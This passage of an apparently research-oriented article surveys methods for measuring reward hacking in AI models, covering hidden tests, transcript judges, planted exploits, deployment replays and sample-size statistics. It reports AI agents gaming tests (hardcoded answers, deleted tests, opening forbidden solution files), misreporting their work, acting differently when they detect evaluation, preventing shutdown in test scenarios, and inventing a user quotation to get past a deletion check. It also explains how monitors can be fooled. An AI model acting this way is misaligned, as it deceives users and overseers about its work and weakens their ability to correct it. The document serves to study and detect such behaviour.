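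These methods suggest what a reward might teach, but a model may not learn every bias in its reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that starts with conversations instead. AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then try to work out whether the model was at fault. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the model ended almost every message over eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue. Each offer was harmless, like each goblin, but together they annoyed the user. The method doesn't require anyone to name the habit beforehand, but it is poorly suited to detecting flattery, which many users enjoy.

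Even after finding such a habit, a developer would have trouble repeating OpenAI's audit of the reward. Suppose 5% of training answers contain flattery and the developer sorts them with the same detector. Only about 27% of the flagged answers would contain flattery, as would about 2% of the rest. If the detector's errors were unrelated to the scores, the difference in average score between the two groups would be about a quarter of the true difference between answers with and without flattery.

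## Coding agents: hidden tests and groups of transcripts

Programs are easier to check than flattery because a developer can run them. Coding agents, AI models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision, usually work toward a score, such as the number of tests a program passes. A developer who keeps some tests hidden can score the same program twice, once on the visible tests and once on the hidden ones. Because both scores come from one program, a gap between them can't be due to differences between populations, though it can be due to differences between the tests.

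### Gains that appear only on the visible tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study by the company Weco AI, measures how often an agent's gains disappear under a hidden evaluation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the full details and a larger follow-up. Agents based on three AI models revised programs over 100 steps, building on the versions with the best visible scores.

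In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent tried to speed up a single operation that AI models run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of that operation by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used the new version. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the visible score came from a small set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

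The researchers counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. They found reward hacking in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations. These figures pool five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes stopped to review their own work for signs of gaming. The version without reviews had rates of 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. Reviewing every new best result lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate to 64.8%, so self-review did not reliably reduce reward hacking.

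On KernelBench, the measure of gaming rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper defines this measure in two ways: as the share of tasks that improved only on the visible score, and as the difference between two success rates. It also doesn't reconcile the 57.8% with the overall 73.8%, so the upward trend is more informative than either figure.

Some of the gains were probably plain exploitation. For example, an agent can speed up an operation by disabling the calculation of gradients, which a model needs to learn. The operation then looks excellent in isolation but is useless in training.

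But honest work can also meet the definition. If an operation takes up 1% of training time and the agent doubles its speed, training takes 99.5% as long as before. Ordinary variation in timing could easily hide a gain this small, and the optimization would then count as reward hacking almost half the time. A hidden test is a held-out measure only if it measures the same quality as the visible test, and the speed of one operation is a different quality from the speed of training.

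Even an agent that achieves nothing could meet the definition. If each new timing of an unchanged program is equally likely to come out slightly faster or slower than the original, the chance that at least one of ten timings looks faster is

$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 99.9\%.$$

The agent keeps the version that looked faster, and a fresh hidden timing has a 50% chance of showing no improvement. But timing noise is unlikely to be the main cause on KernelBench. Without self-review, the visible improvement exceeded the hidden one by an average of 70% to 96% of the original speed, depending on the model. Noise rarely produces gaps that large, but an honest doubling of one small operation's speed would produce one.

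### Overfitting and luck

On ALE-Bench, the researchers equate reward hacking with overfitting the visible test cases. A program overfits when it works better on the cases used to develop it than on new ones, which can happen without any trick.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods, using results from six models. The prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had reduced the error on the six models, as asked, but six were too few to learn from.

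Luck also inflates the score when an agent keeps the best of many attempts. Imagine ten equally good programs, each of which would pass half of all possible tests. On 50 visible tests, their pass rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 11 points above its true rate on average, and the best of 100 would score about 18 points above it. The real effect is smaller because successive revisions of one program tend to pass and fail the same tests. Still, a gap that grows between step 10 and step 100 is not by itself a sign of exploitation.

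In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Luck must explain part of the difference, because each run had only 10 to 50 visible cases, and in 19 of the 25 runs the chosen version beat the runner-up by at most one case. But luck isn't the whole explanation, since in 14 runs agents had tailored a version to the categories of task they could see.

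*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, attributes such gaps to gaming of self-reported scores, overfitting from reusing the same data, and noise that lets lucky versions survive. The gap in scores combines all three, so separating them requires looking at what the agent did.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, did this for three commercial coding agents. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, so the hidden tests were no harder than the visible ones. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the three agents made 435 submissions. Going by the published percentages, only nine of these passed every visible test and failed a hidden one:

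- Four were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly.
- Three were partial solutions that relied on patterns in the tests, for instance by always answering 0 for large inputs.
- Two were clear hacks, with answers to particular tests written into the program.

The hidden tests also missed three of the five clear hacks. In two of them, the program failed some visible tests too, and in the third, the program was correct even though the agent had altered the testing script. So exploitation doesn't always produce a hidden-test gap, and a gap can have other causes.

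### When the hidden tests are harder

*SpecBench* has 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests are deliberately more demanding and combine features that the written specification already requires.

The most extreme result was a "compiler" that only looked up answers in a 2,900-line table, where the agent had stored the correct output for each visible test after working it out in advance. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

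Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, mainly because they did worse on the hidden tests. Lack of skill explains this more naturally than a greater tendency to game the tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features. The gap for one database task shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently do the work when the tests required it. But for the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

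Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision, without using *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, because its developers had tested it only on valid ones. The researchers call this 14.5-point gap reward hacking as well, but the compiler was developed without the visible tests, so gaming them can't explain the gap. The compiler is more useful as a reference, because it suggests that 14.5 points of a gap on this task can come from what the hidden tests cover. The median gap was 55 points for agents that did optimize against the visible tests. The comparison is rough, since a less capable compiler would probably lose more than 14.5 points on the hidden tests even without gaming.

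### Reading transcripts one at a time or together

A developer who has no good hidden tests can look at the transcript, the record of an agent's messages, commands and results. There are usually too many for people to read, so another AI model acts as judge. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether judges do better when they can compare transcripts. (Their collection is called TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the score of the same name that measures how early a model reaches its answer.)

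The collection has 517 transcripts, of which 249 are honest, and covers 54 kinds of exploit. Claude wrote them as realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages, and three software engineers reviewed them. The judges saw groups of one, five or ten transcripts and had to decide which involved reward hacking and describe what the agent had done. The researchers varied the share of honest transcripts in a group from 25% to 90%.

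The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. Deshpande and colleagues define these as macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, though they summarize the second as the share of hacks detected. With equal numbers of hacked and honest transcripts, a judge that never accused an honest agent would score 45% by catching about 12% of the hacks, and 63% by catching about 34%. Comparison with other transcripts clearly helped, but 63% is still a poor score, since flipping a coin would score about 50% on the same mix.

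A judge that reads only one transcript has no example of how an honest agent behaves for comparison, so an odd step may look like a stylistic choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had this problem in an extreme form. When it read transcripts one at a time, it never flagged an honest one but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten transcripts together.

Most of the benefit came from the first few transcripts added to a group. On average, judges improved by about 35% at identifying the right kind of exploit when groups grew from one transcript to five, and much less when they grew from five to ten. The limit may be the amount of text, since ten long transcripts nearly fill some judges' context windows. The transcripts also came from separately invented projects. Reinforcement learning often produces several attempts at the same task, which might be easier to compare, but the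 researchers didn't test this.

### When most of the group is hacking

All the judges got worse at naming exploits as the share of honest transcripts fell. A single hack stands out in a group of ten that is 90% honest, but at 25%, seven or eight of the ten are hacks and the honest transcripts are the exceptions. The instructions may have added to the decline, because they told the judge to compare transcripts and look for outliers.

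The same thing would happen if someone judged the bonus office's clerks against their own average of 54%. This is a problem for anyone monitoring a model in training, because hacking can appear in most of the model's answers, as it did with the small Qwen models. Groups of transcripts drawn only from such a model would be hardest to judge when hacking was most common. Adding transcripts from the starting model, or from another model known to be fairly honest, would give the judge a better comparison.

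*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of transcripts without a judge deciding what counts as hacking. An AI model summarizes every action, and software places similar summaries close together on a map. The software then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person reads a few examples.

They used this method to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, often searched the project's saved history, where the original code was still available. A single search like this looks harmless. When the researchers showed an AI judge one from another benchmark, the judge called it "a routine investigation step".

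After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each. For any one model, a loss of two tasks could be due to chance.

The flaw was easy to find because one model exploited it much more than the rest. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally often, and that a rare misbehavior may not show up on the map. A difference between groups can also be innocent, since models may debug differently.

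### Exploits that depend on meaning

Deshpande and colleagues distinguish syntactic exploits, which manipulate the mechanics of the evaluation (such as deleting a failing test), from semantic exploits, which subvert what the user wanted (such as padding a program with pointless comments to make it look well documented). On a scale from 0 to 1, judges scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 at naming the syntactic kinds and 0 to 0.4 at naming the semantic kinds.

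When an agent deletes a test, a judge can point to the line in the transcript where it happened. When an agent pads its code with comments, each line may be acceptable, so the judge has to consider what the comments are for and how many a sensible programmer would write. Judges also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or if the agent had admitted that its code was inefficient. Sometimes they noticed the bad code but attributed it to poor engineering.

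That last judgment is sometimes reasonable. The 54 kinds of exploit include needlessly slow algorithms and unused software libraries, which also appear in honest programmers' code. Some semantic exploits are therefore borderline cases like those the insurance clerks handled, and a judge can disagree with the label without having missed anything. The low scores probably reflect both exploits that judges missed and unclear categories. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed perfectly on some syntactic exploits but only 70% of the time on style manipulation.

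### Planting exploits to learn the true rate

Judges are easier to evaluate if we know for certain which agents cheated. To make this possible, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the exploits themselves in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had AI models play 21 text games, such as Wordle, with access to a simulated file system that might contain the answer or the game's source code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the model could find its opponent's instructions and read or change them. Software recorded whether the model used the exploit.

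Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for changing an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for using a bug. In separate experiments, models generally hacked more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but not to zero.

These records could be used to calibrate a judge, though Roth, Samanta and colleagues didn't do this. For example, if 172 of 1,000 transcripts contain a recorded exploit, and a judge flags 103 of those and 41 of the other 828, it catches about 60% of the transcripts with exploits and wrongly flags about 5% of the rest. A developer can then use these two rates to correct the judge's count for a model whose true exploit rate is unknown.

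The rates apply only if the judge sees the same kind of evidence in both places. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a judge on known exploits and known honest work. When set to falsely flag 5% of honest transcripts, the judge caught 82% of the exploits if it saw the agent's reasoning and 44% if it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

Planted exploits also give the true rate only for the planted kinds of cheating. An agent that cheats in another way is labeled honest, and a judge that flags it is marked wrong. In the example, suppose 30 of the 828 transcripts labeled honest contain an unplanted hack, and the judge flags 18 of those 30. The judge has then falsely accused 23 of 798 honest agents, which is 2.9% rather than 5%.

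*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) acknowledges this limit and describes its rates as lower bounds. It extends the method to 89 realistic programming tasks by leaving the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin". Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero with an instruction not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning.

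Opening a file isn't always cheating either. In one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to start again without them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe a note in the folder as discouraging exploration, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. The flags are more convincing in runs where the agent had instructions to stay away from the files.

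A model's rate for one exploit may poorly predict its rate for others. Of four models also run on two other benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. Each of the four cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, and on at most 2% of the problems in *EvilGenie*. A judge's accuracy may vary as much from one exploit to another. Opening a forbidden file leaves an obvious line in a transcript, so a judge calibrated on planted files will probably catch fewer of the semantic exploits than its measured rate suggests.

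## Building the comparison for a deployed model

In the coding-agent studies, researchers chose the tasks. The developer of a deployed model would rather know how often the model games its reward on the tasks users give it. This proposed design combines parts of the earlier cases. Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, but none of those studies used them all together.

Suppose a developer has a coding assistant whose training included a score for the summary it writes at the end of each task. The developer suspects that the assistant has learned to claim it tested its work when it tested little or nothing. Any single claim is hard to fault, because people disagree about how much checking counts as testing. The developer can still ask whether unsupported claims have become more common, and whether the score caused the increase.

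### Choosing a reference

| Reference | What stays the same | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Prompts, tools and judge | Everything else the model learned in training, including real skill |
| Twin trained without the suspect reward | Prompts, tools, judge and the rest of the training | Chance differences between training runs |
| Previous release | Prompts, tools and judge | New data, size and training methods |
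| Same model where no grader applies | The model | Different tasks, and habits that carry over |
| Human work | At best, the task | Skill, tools and people's own incentives |

The starting model is usually the easiest of these to justify, but it must be able to do the task. A model that has only learned to predict text might make no false claims simply because it never writes a summary. A better choice is a version saved just before reinforcement learning that can hold a conversation and use tools. That version may still have learned the habit from training on an earlier model's answers, as GPT-5.5 may have done with goblins.

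A twin isolates the suspect reward much better, as in the earlier experiments that trained models with and without a loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) made such a comparison with a small Qwen model, running each version of the training ten times with the data in a different order each time.

Repeating the training runs matters because the precision of a twin comparison depends on the number of runs as well as the number of outputs. If the hacking rates of runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between one model and one twin has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even with a million outputs from each. Few developers could afford ten full runs of a large model. They could instead copy the model late in training and repeat only the last stage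 with and without the suspect reward, but this would miss anything the model had learned from the reward earlier.

The previous release is a convenient reference population and good for catching sudden changes, but the comparison will show no gap if both releases make unsupported claims in 5% of tasks.

Using the same model on ungraded tasks avoids the need for a second model, but its behavior there may still reflect its training on graded ones. The goblins spread to prompts where nothing rewarded them, and a model may reason about a grader that the prompt does not mention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that at the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most long coding episodes whose prompts did not mention grading.

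Human work is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a reward, because programmers also exaggerate how much they tested, and much of their recent code was written with AI help. Human work is mainly useful for showing the people who label the outputs what a reasonable claim looks like.

The starting model should therefore be the main reference, with a few small twins to estimate how much of the gap comes from the suspect reward.

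### Replaying real work

Before looking at results, the developer should write down what counts as an unsupported claim, finalize the judge's instructions and choose the analysis. Otherwise they could easily keep adjusting the definition until the gap looked as large or small as they wanted.

Then both models answer the same real prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI developed the replay method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. An AI grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release.

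The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely between behaviors. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented the results of its tools in 65 of every 100,000 answers. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and it did so in 207. The forecast was poor for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and there were 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for most of the behaviors whose rates changed a lot.

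The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

This is a bigger problem for a coding assistant, which may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and outside services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could use the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool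 calls and read-only network access.

Replaying both models in the same environment removes errors that affect them equally, but not all errors. For example, if the simulated test runner is broken, both models may report honestly that they couldn't test anything, and the gap between them will disappear.

The judge shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

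### Reweighting, reward strength and controls

Hacking tends to increase with difficulty, as Roth and colleagues found in text games, so the mix of tasks can change the result. Suppose the starting model makes unsupported claims in 1% of easy tasks and 3% of hard ones, and the trained model in 1.2% and 6%. In a test set where half the tasks are hard, the averages are 2.0% and 3.6%, a gap of 1.6 points. If only a tenth of real tasks are hard, the averages are

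$$0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9\times1.2+0.1\times6=1.68\%,$$

and the gap is about 0.5 points. A plain random sample of real prompts needs no reweighting, but it may contain too few hard tasks to study. The developer can deliberately include more of them, then give each type of task its real weight when calculating the average.

Comparing rates in real use before and after a release would be much less reliable, because people's requests change. For the typical misbehavior in Williams and colleagues' data, weekly rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the system prompt.

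The next step is to check whether the shift grows with the strength of the reward, as it did for hospitals after 1988. The developer could train small twins with the summary score at zero, half, full and double strength. Another option, which takes less compute, is to measure how much a claim of testing raises the existing score in each type of task, by scoring pairs of summaries that differ only in that claim. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

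| Type of task | Extra reward for claiming to have tested | Rise in unsupported claims since the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 0 | 0.1 points |
| Small fixes | 0.1 | 0.4 points |
| New features | 0.2 | 0.7 points |
| Large rewrites | 0.3 | 1.0 point |

Each extra 0.1 of reward goes with another 0.3 points. This is good evidence but not proof, because large rewrites are also the hardest to test, and that difficulty alone might produce the same pattern. Twins don't have this problem, since the developer sets the strength of the reward independently of the tasks. It would be a mistake to automatically subtract the 0.1-point rise in explanations of code, where the reward is zero, because the rise could be either unrelated drift or a habit spreading from other tasks.

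The developer should also track a few behaviors that the reward is unlikely to affect, such as how the assistant formats dates or whether it misdescribes the size of a file. The study of false diagnoses used delirium codes for this purpose. If the judge's results show that errors about file sizes have risen as much as unsupported claims of testing, the cause is probably something general, such as longer summaries with more statements to get wrong.

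Finally, people should check a random sample of outputs from both models by hand, seeing the full record of commands but not which model produced each output. The sample has to include outputs that nobody suspects, as with random tax audits.

### How many outputs it takes

Suppose the true rate of unsupported claims is 2.0% in the starting model and 2.5% in the trained one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent outputs needed from each model is

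$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0244)}{0.005^2}\approx13{,}800.$$

Real outputs are clustered by user, because one person's tasks resemble each other. If each user contributes $m$ outputs and the correlation between outputs from the same user is $\rho$, the required number of outputs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 10 outputs per user and a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs about 20,000 outputs from each model. With 50 per user, it needs about 48,000. The developer therefore needs fewer outputs if it samples only a few tasks from each of many users.

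Ten outputs from one long session may provide little more information than a single output, because they can be strongly correlated. When Roth and colleagues had three models play series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over between games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

Replaying the same prompts through both models reduces the number of prompts needed, because any model is more likely to make false claims on some tasks than on others. If the two models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, about 9,700 prompts are enough instead of 13,800, before allowing for clustering.

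For rare behaviors, the judge's false alarms may be a bigger obstacle than the number of outputs needed. Calculator hacking rose from 11.0 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. Detecting that rise would take about 62,000 answers from each model, which is feasible for a large developer. But a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers would raise 2,000 false alarms for every 35 real cases. To keep false alarms below the number of real cases, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 2,800.

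### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest outputs that it leaves alone. If both are known, the true rate is

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the detector that flagged 70% of hacked answers and 10% of clean ones. Assume a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 98%. If the judge flags 3% of the trained model's outputs and 2% of the starting model's, the true rates are

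$$\frac{0.03-0.02}{0.61}\approx1.6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.02-0.02}{0.61}=0\%.$$

All the flags on the starting model are false alarms, and so are about two-thirds of those on the trained model.

The rates depend heavily on the judge's specificity. If it is really 98.5%, they become 2.4% and 0.8%. If it is 97%, the first becomes zero and the second becomes negative, which is impossible. But the gap between the models stays at 1.6 or 1.7 points in every case, provided the judge makes mistakes equally often with both.

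The judge's mistakes make the gap harder to detect. With this judge, true rates of 2.0% and 2.5% would appear as about 3.2% and 3.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 55,000 independent outputs from each model, four times as many as with a perfect judge.

Measuring the judge's accuracy also takes a lot of work. People would have to check about 3,000 honest outputs to know specificity to within half a percentage point. Sensitivity is harder to measure. Among 10,000 outputs from the trained model in the example, the judge would flag 300 and miss about 60 real cases among the other 9,700. A random sample of 500 unflagged outputs would contain only about three of those missed cases.

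### If the model has learned to persuade the judge

The correction fails when training changes how convincing the false claims are. For example, the true rate might double while the trained model writes such plausible summaries that the judge catches only 25% of cases instead of 63%.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsupported claims | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Share that the judge catches | 63% | 25% |
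| Rate of flagged outputs | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Corrected rate, using 63% for both | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Corrected rate, using each model's own figure | 2.0% | 4.0% |

With a single correction, the developer would conclude that training had reduced the problem by a quarter.

The danger is greatest if the judge was used in training. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once a model was training against it. A judge that was not used in training is safer, but it may share the weaknesses of the reward model that was.

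The remedy is to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each model. About 50 known cases from each would be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 63% from one of 25%. Finding 50 by hand at a rate of 2% means reading about 2,500 outputs, so planted exploits, where software records the cheating, would save a lot of time. But a judge might perform differently on planted exploits than on vague claims of testing. For those claims, checking the commands the assistant ran would be better than trusting its summary or a reader's impression, since Wen and colleagues found that human raters can be persuaded too.

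### A better model is also a different model

A critic could accept all the statistics and still object that a more capable model *should* behave differently. In the running example, the starting model might claim to have tested its work in 20% of tasks, with a tenth of those claims false. The trained model might claim it in 50% of tasks, with a twentieth false. Unsupported claims then rise from

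$$0.20\times0.10=2.0\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad0.50\times0.05=2.5\%$$

of all tasks, although each claim has become twice as reliable. The rise would be real and statistically significant, and it would be absurd to call it evidence of increased gaming. The developer needs to report the share of claims that are false as well as the share of tasks with a false claim.

More capable models may also take on longer tasks and run more commands, which creates more opportunities for cheating and for false alarms by the judge. Comparing only tasks that both models complete is a poor fix, because it would discard many of the hardest tasks, where hacking is most common.

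A twin answers the objection best, because it should gain most of the same skills. Without one, the developer needs a held-out measure, such as the number of faults that independent tests find in the code. If claims of testing became more common but faults didn't fall, gaming would be the more likely explanation. If faults fell sharply, most of the new claims would probably be true. If the work improved and exaggeration also increased, the two effects would still be hard to separate.

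### Will the model notice the test?

The comparison can also fail because the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose the trained model makes unsupported claims in 4% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognizes as tests, while the starting model doesn't recognize tests and makes them in 2% of both. If the trained model recognizes half the test tasks, its measured rate is 2.5%, and the measured gap is 0.5 points instead of the true 2. If it recognizes 80% of them, its measured rate is 1.6%, and it looks better than the starting model.

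Replaying real prompts greatly reduces this risk. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those from standard evaluations. Many of the standard tests had features that made them easy to recognize, such as exam-style questions.

Serious misbehavior may require situations that rarely arise, so developers use invented scenarios as well as replays. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, has one AI model play the user and simulate the tools while another model does the task. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how convincing these scenarios are. An AI judge saw one audit transcript and one from real use and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would be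 wrong half the time.

In five scenarios where the tests were impossible to pass honestly, ordinary audits fooled the judge 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%, and the judge was much less likely to say that an audit looked "too clean".

The added realism made no significant difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only 50 audits. If about half of them involved hacking, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about 28 percentage points. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more in the realistic audits, again with large margins of error. The real transcripts were also few, and one of the two sets was 25 sessions from Kissane's own work, which had lower stakes than most audits.

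Sometimes the situation itself reveals that it is a test. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real resources alone left the success rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge was suspicious of even real conversations when they contained harmful requests. A perfectly realistic audit may be impossible for such situations.

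The newest models make this more pressing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a coding task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used only one environment. The line may also have worked partly by reminding the model to behave.

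Anthropic has looked for signs of this inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found that Mythos 5.2 internally recognized a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the choices changed, or in which direction. Running every prompt with and without a line like peralice's, on both the starting and trained models, would give a rough estimate. If the trained model's rate fell much further than the starting model's, its measured rate in tests would be best treated as a minimum.

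### What developers publish

Williams and colleagues' paper comes closest to giving a published rate of reward hacking in public use. For every 100,000 answers, they report 35.2 cases of calculator hacking and 259 in which GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work it hadn't finished. These rates count flagged answers and aren't corrected for the grader's mistakes. They leave out coding sessions in Codex, business accounts, access through the API (the interface for other companies' software) and conversations with attached files, which probably include much of the work where reward hacking matters most. OpenAI says it has begun to use the replay method alongside its other safety checks before release.

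Anthropic publishes more about training and its staff's use of its models than about customers' use. The figures in its September system card differ greatly because they measure different things.

| What Anthropic measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 working around restrictions, per monitored internal completion | below 0.01% |
| Mythos 5.1 cheating and earning a reward for it, in coding training | about 0.06% |
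| Attempts at such cheating in training, Mythos 5.1 and recent models | roughly 20% to 28% |
| Mythos 5.1 hacking in new computer-use tests | around 15% |

The first figure is a rate per completion, and a long task can involve hundreds of completions. If a task takes 200 completions and the cases are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that almost 2% of tasks contain at least one case. The rate per task would be lower if several cases fell in the same task. The monitored completions include evaluations as well as ordinary work. The cases were not trivial, and in one the model got past a check on deletions by inventing a quotation in which the user approved them.

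The 0.06% rate is lower than the 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Part of the improvement might come from training tasks with fewer loopholes, and Anthropic warns that differences in the mix of tasks can limit such comparisons. Rates can also be much higher on tests designed to tempt a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of published evaluations, reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview hacked at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and at 20.0% when instructed not to hack.

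To make such figures comparable, a developer would have to publish the number and mix of tasks, the judge's error rates, and the rate for a reference model on the same prompts. Anthropic's comparisons of several models on shared training tasks are a good start.

### What an outsider could do

An outside auditor usually has the finished model but lacks the starting model, the users' conversations and the full written reasoning. The auditor can still replay public conversations, such as the million in WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024 and come from users who got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat prompts and compared the results with rates in real use.

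Their estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, that is accurate enough to tell common misbehaviors from rare ones, but not to tell 2.0% from 2.5%. Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge only increased the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, so old chats are a poor substitute for real sessions with a coding assistant.

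Comparing models with each other is more promising, because they can all answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, their ranking agreed with the Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs. However, both methods may have measured the same general quality. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might favor its own company's answers. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

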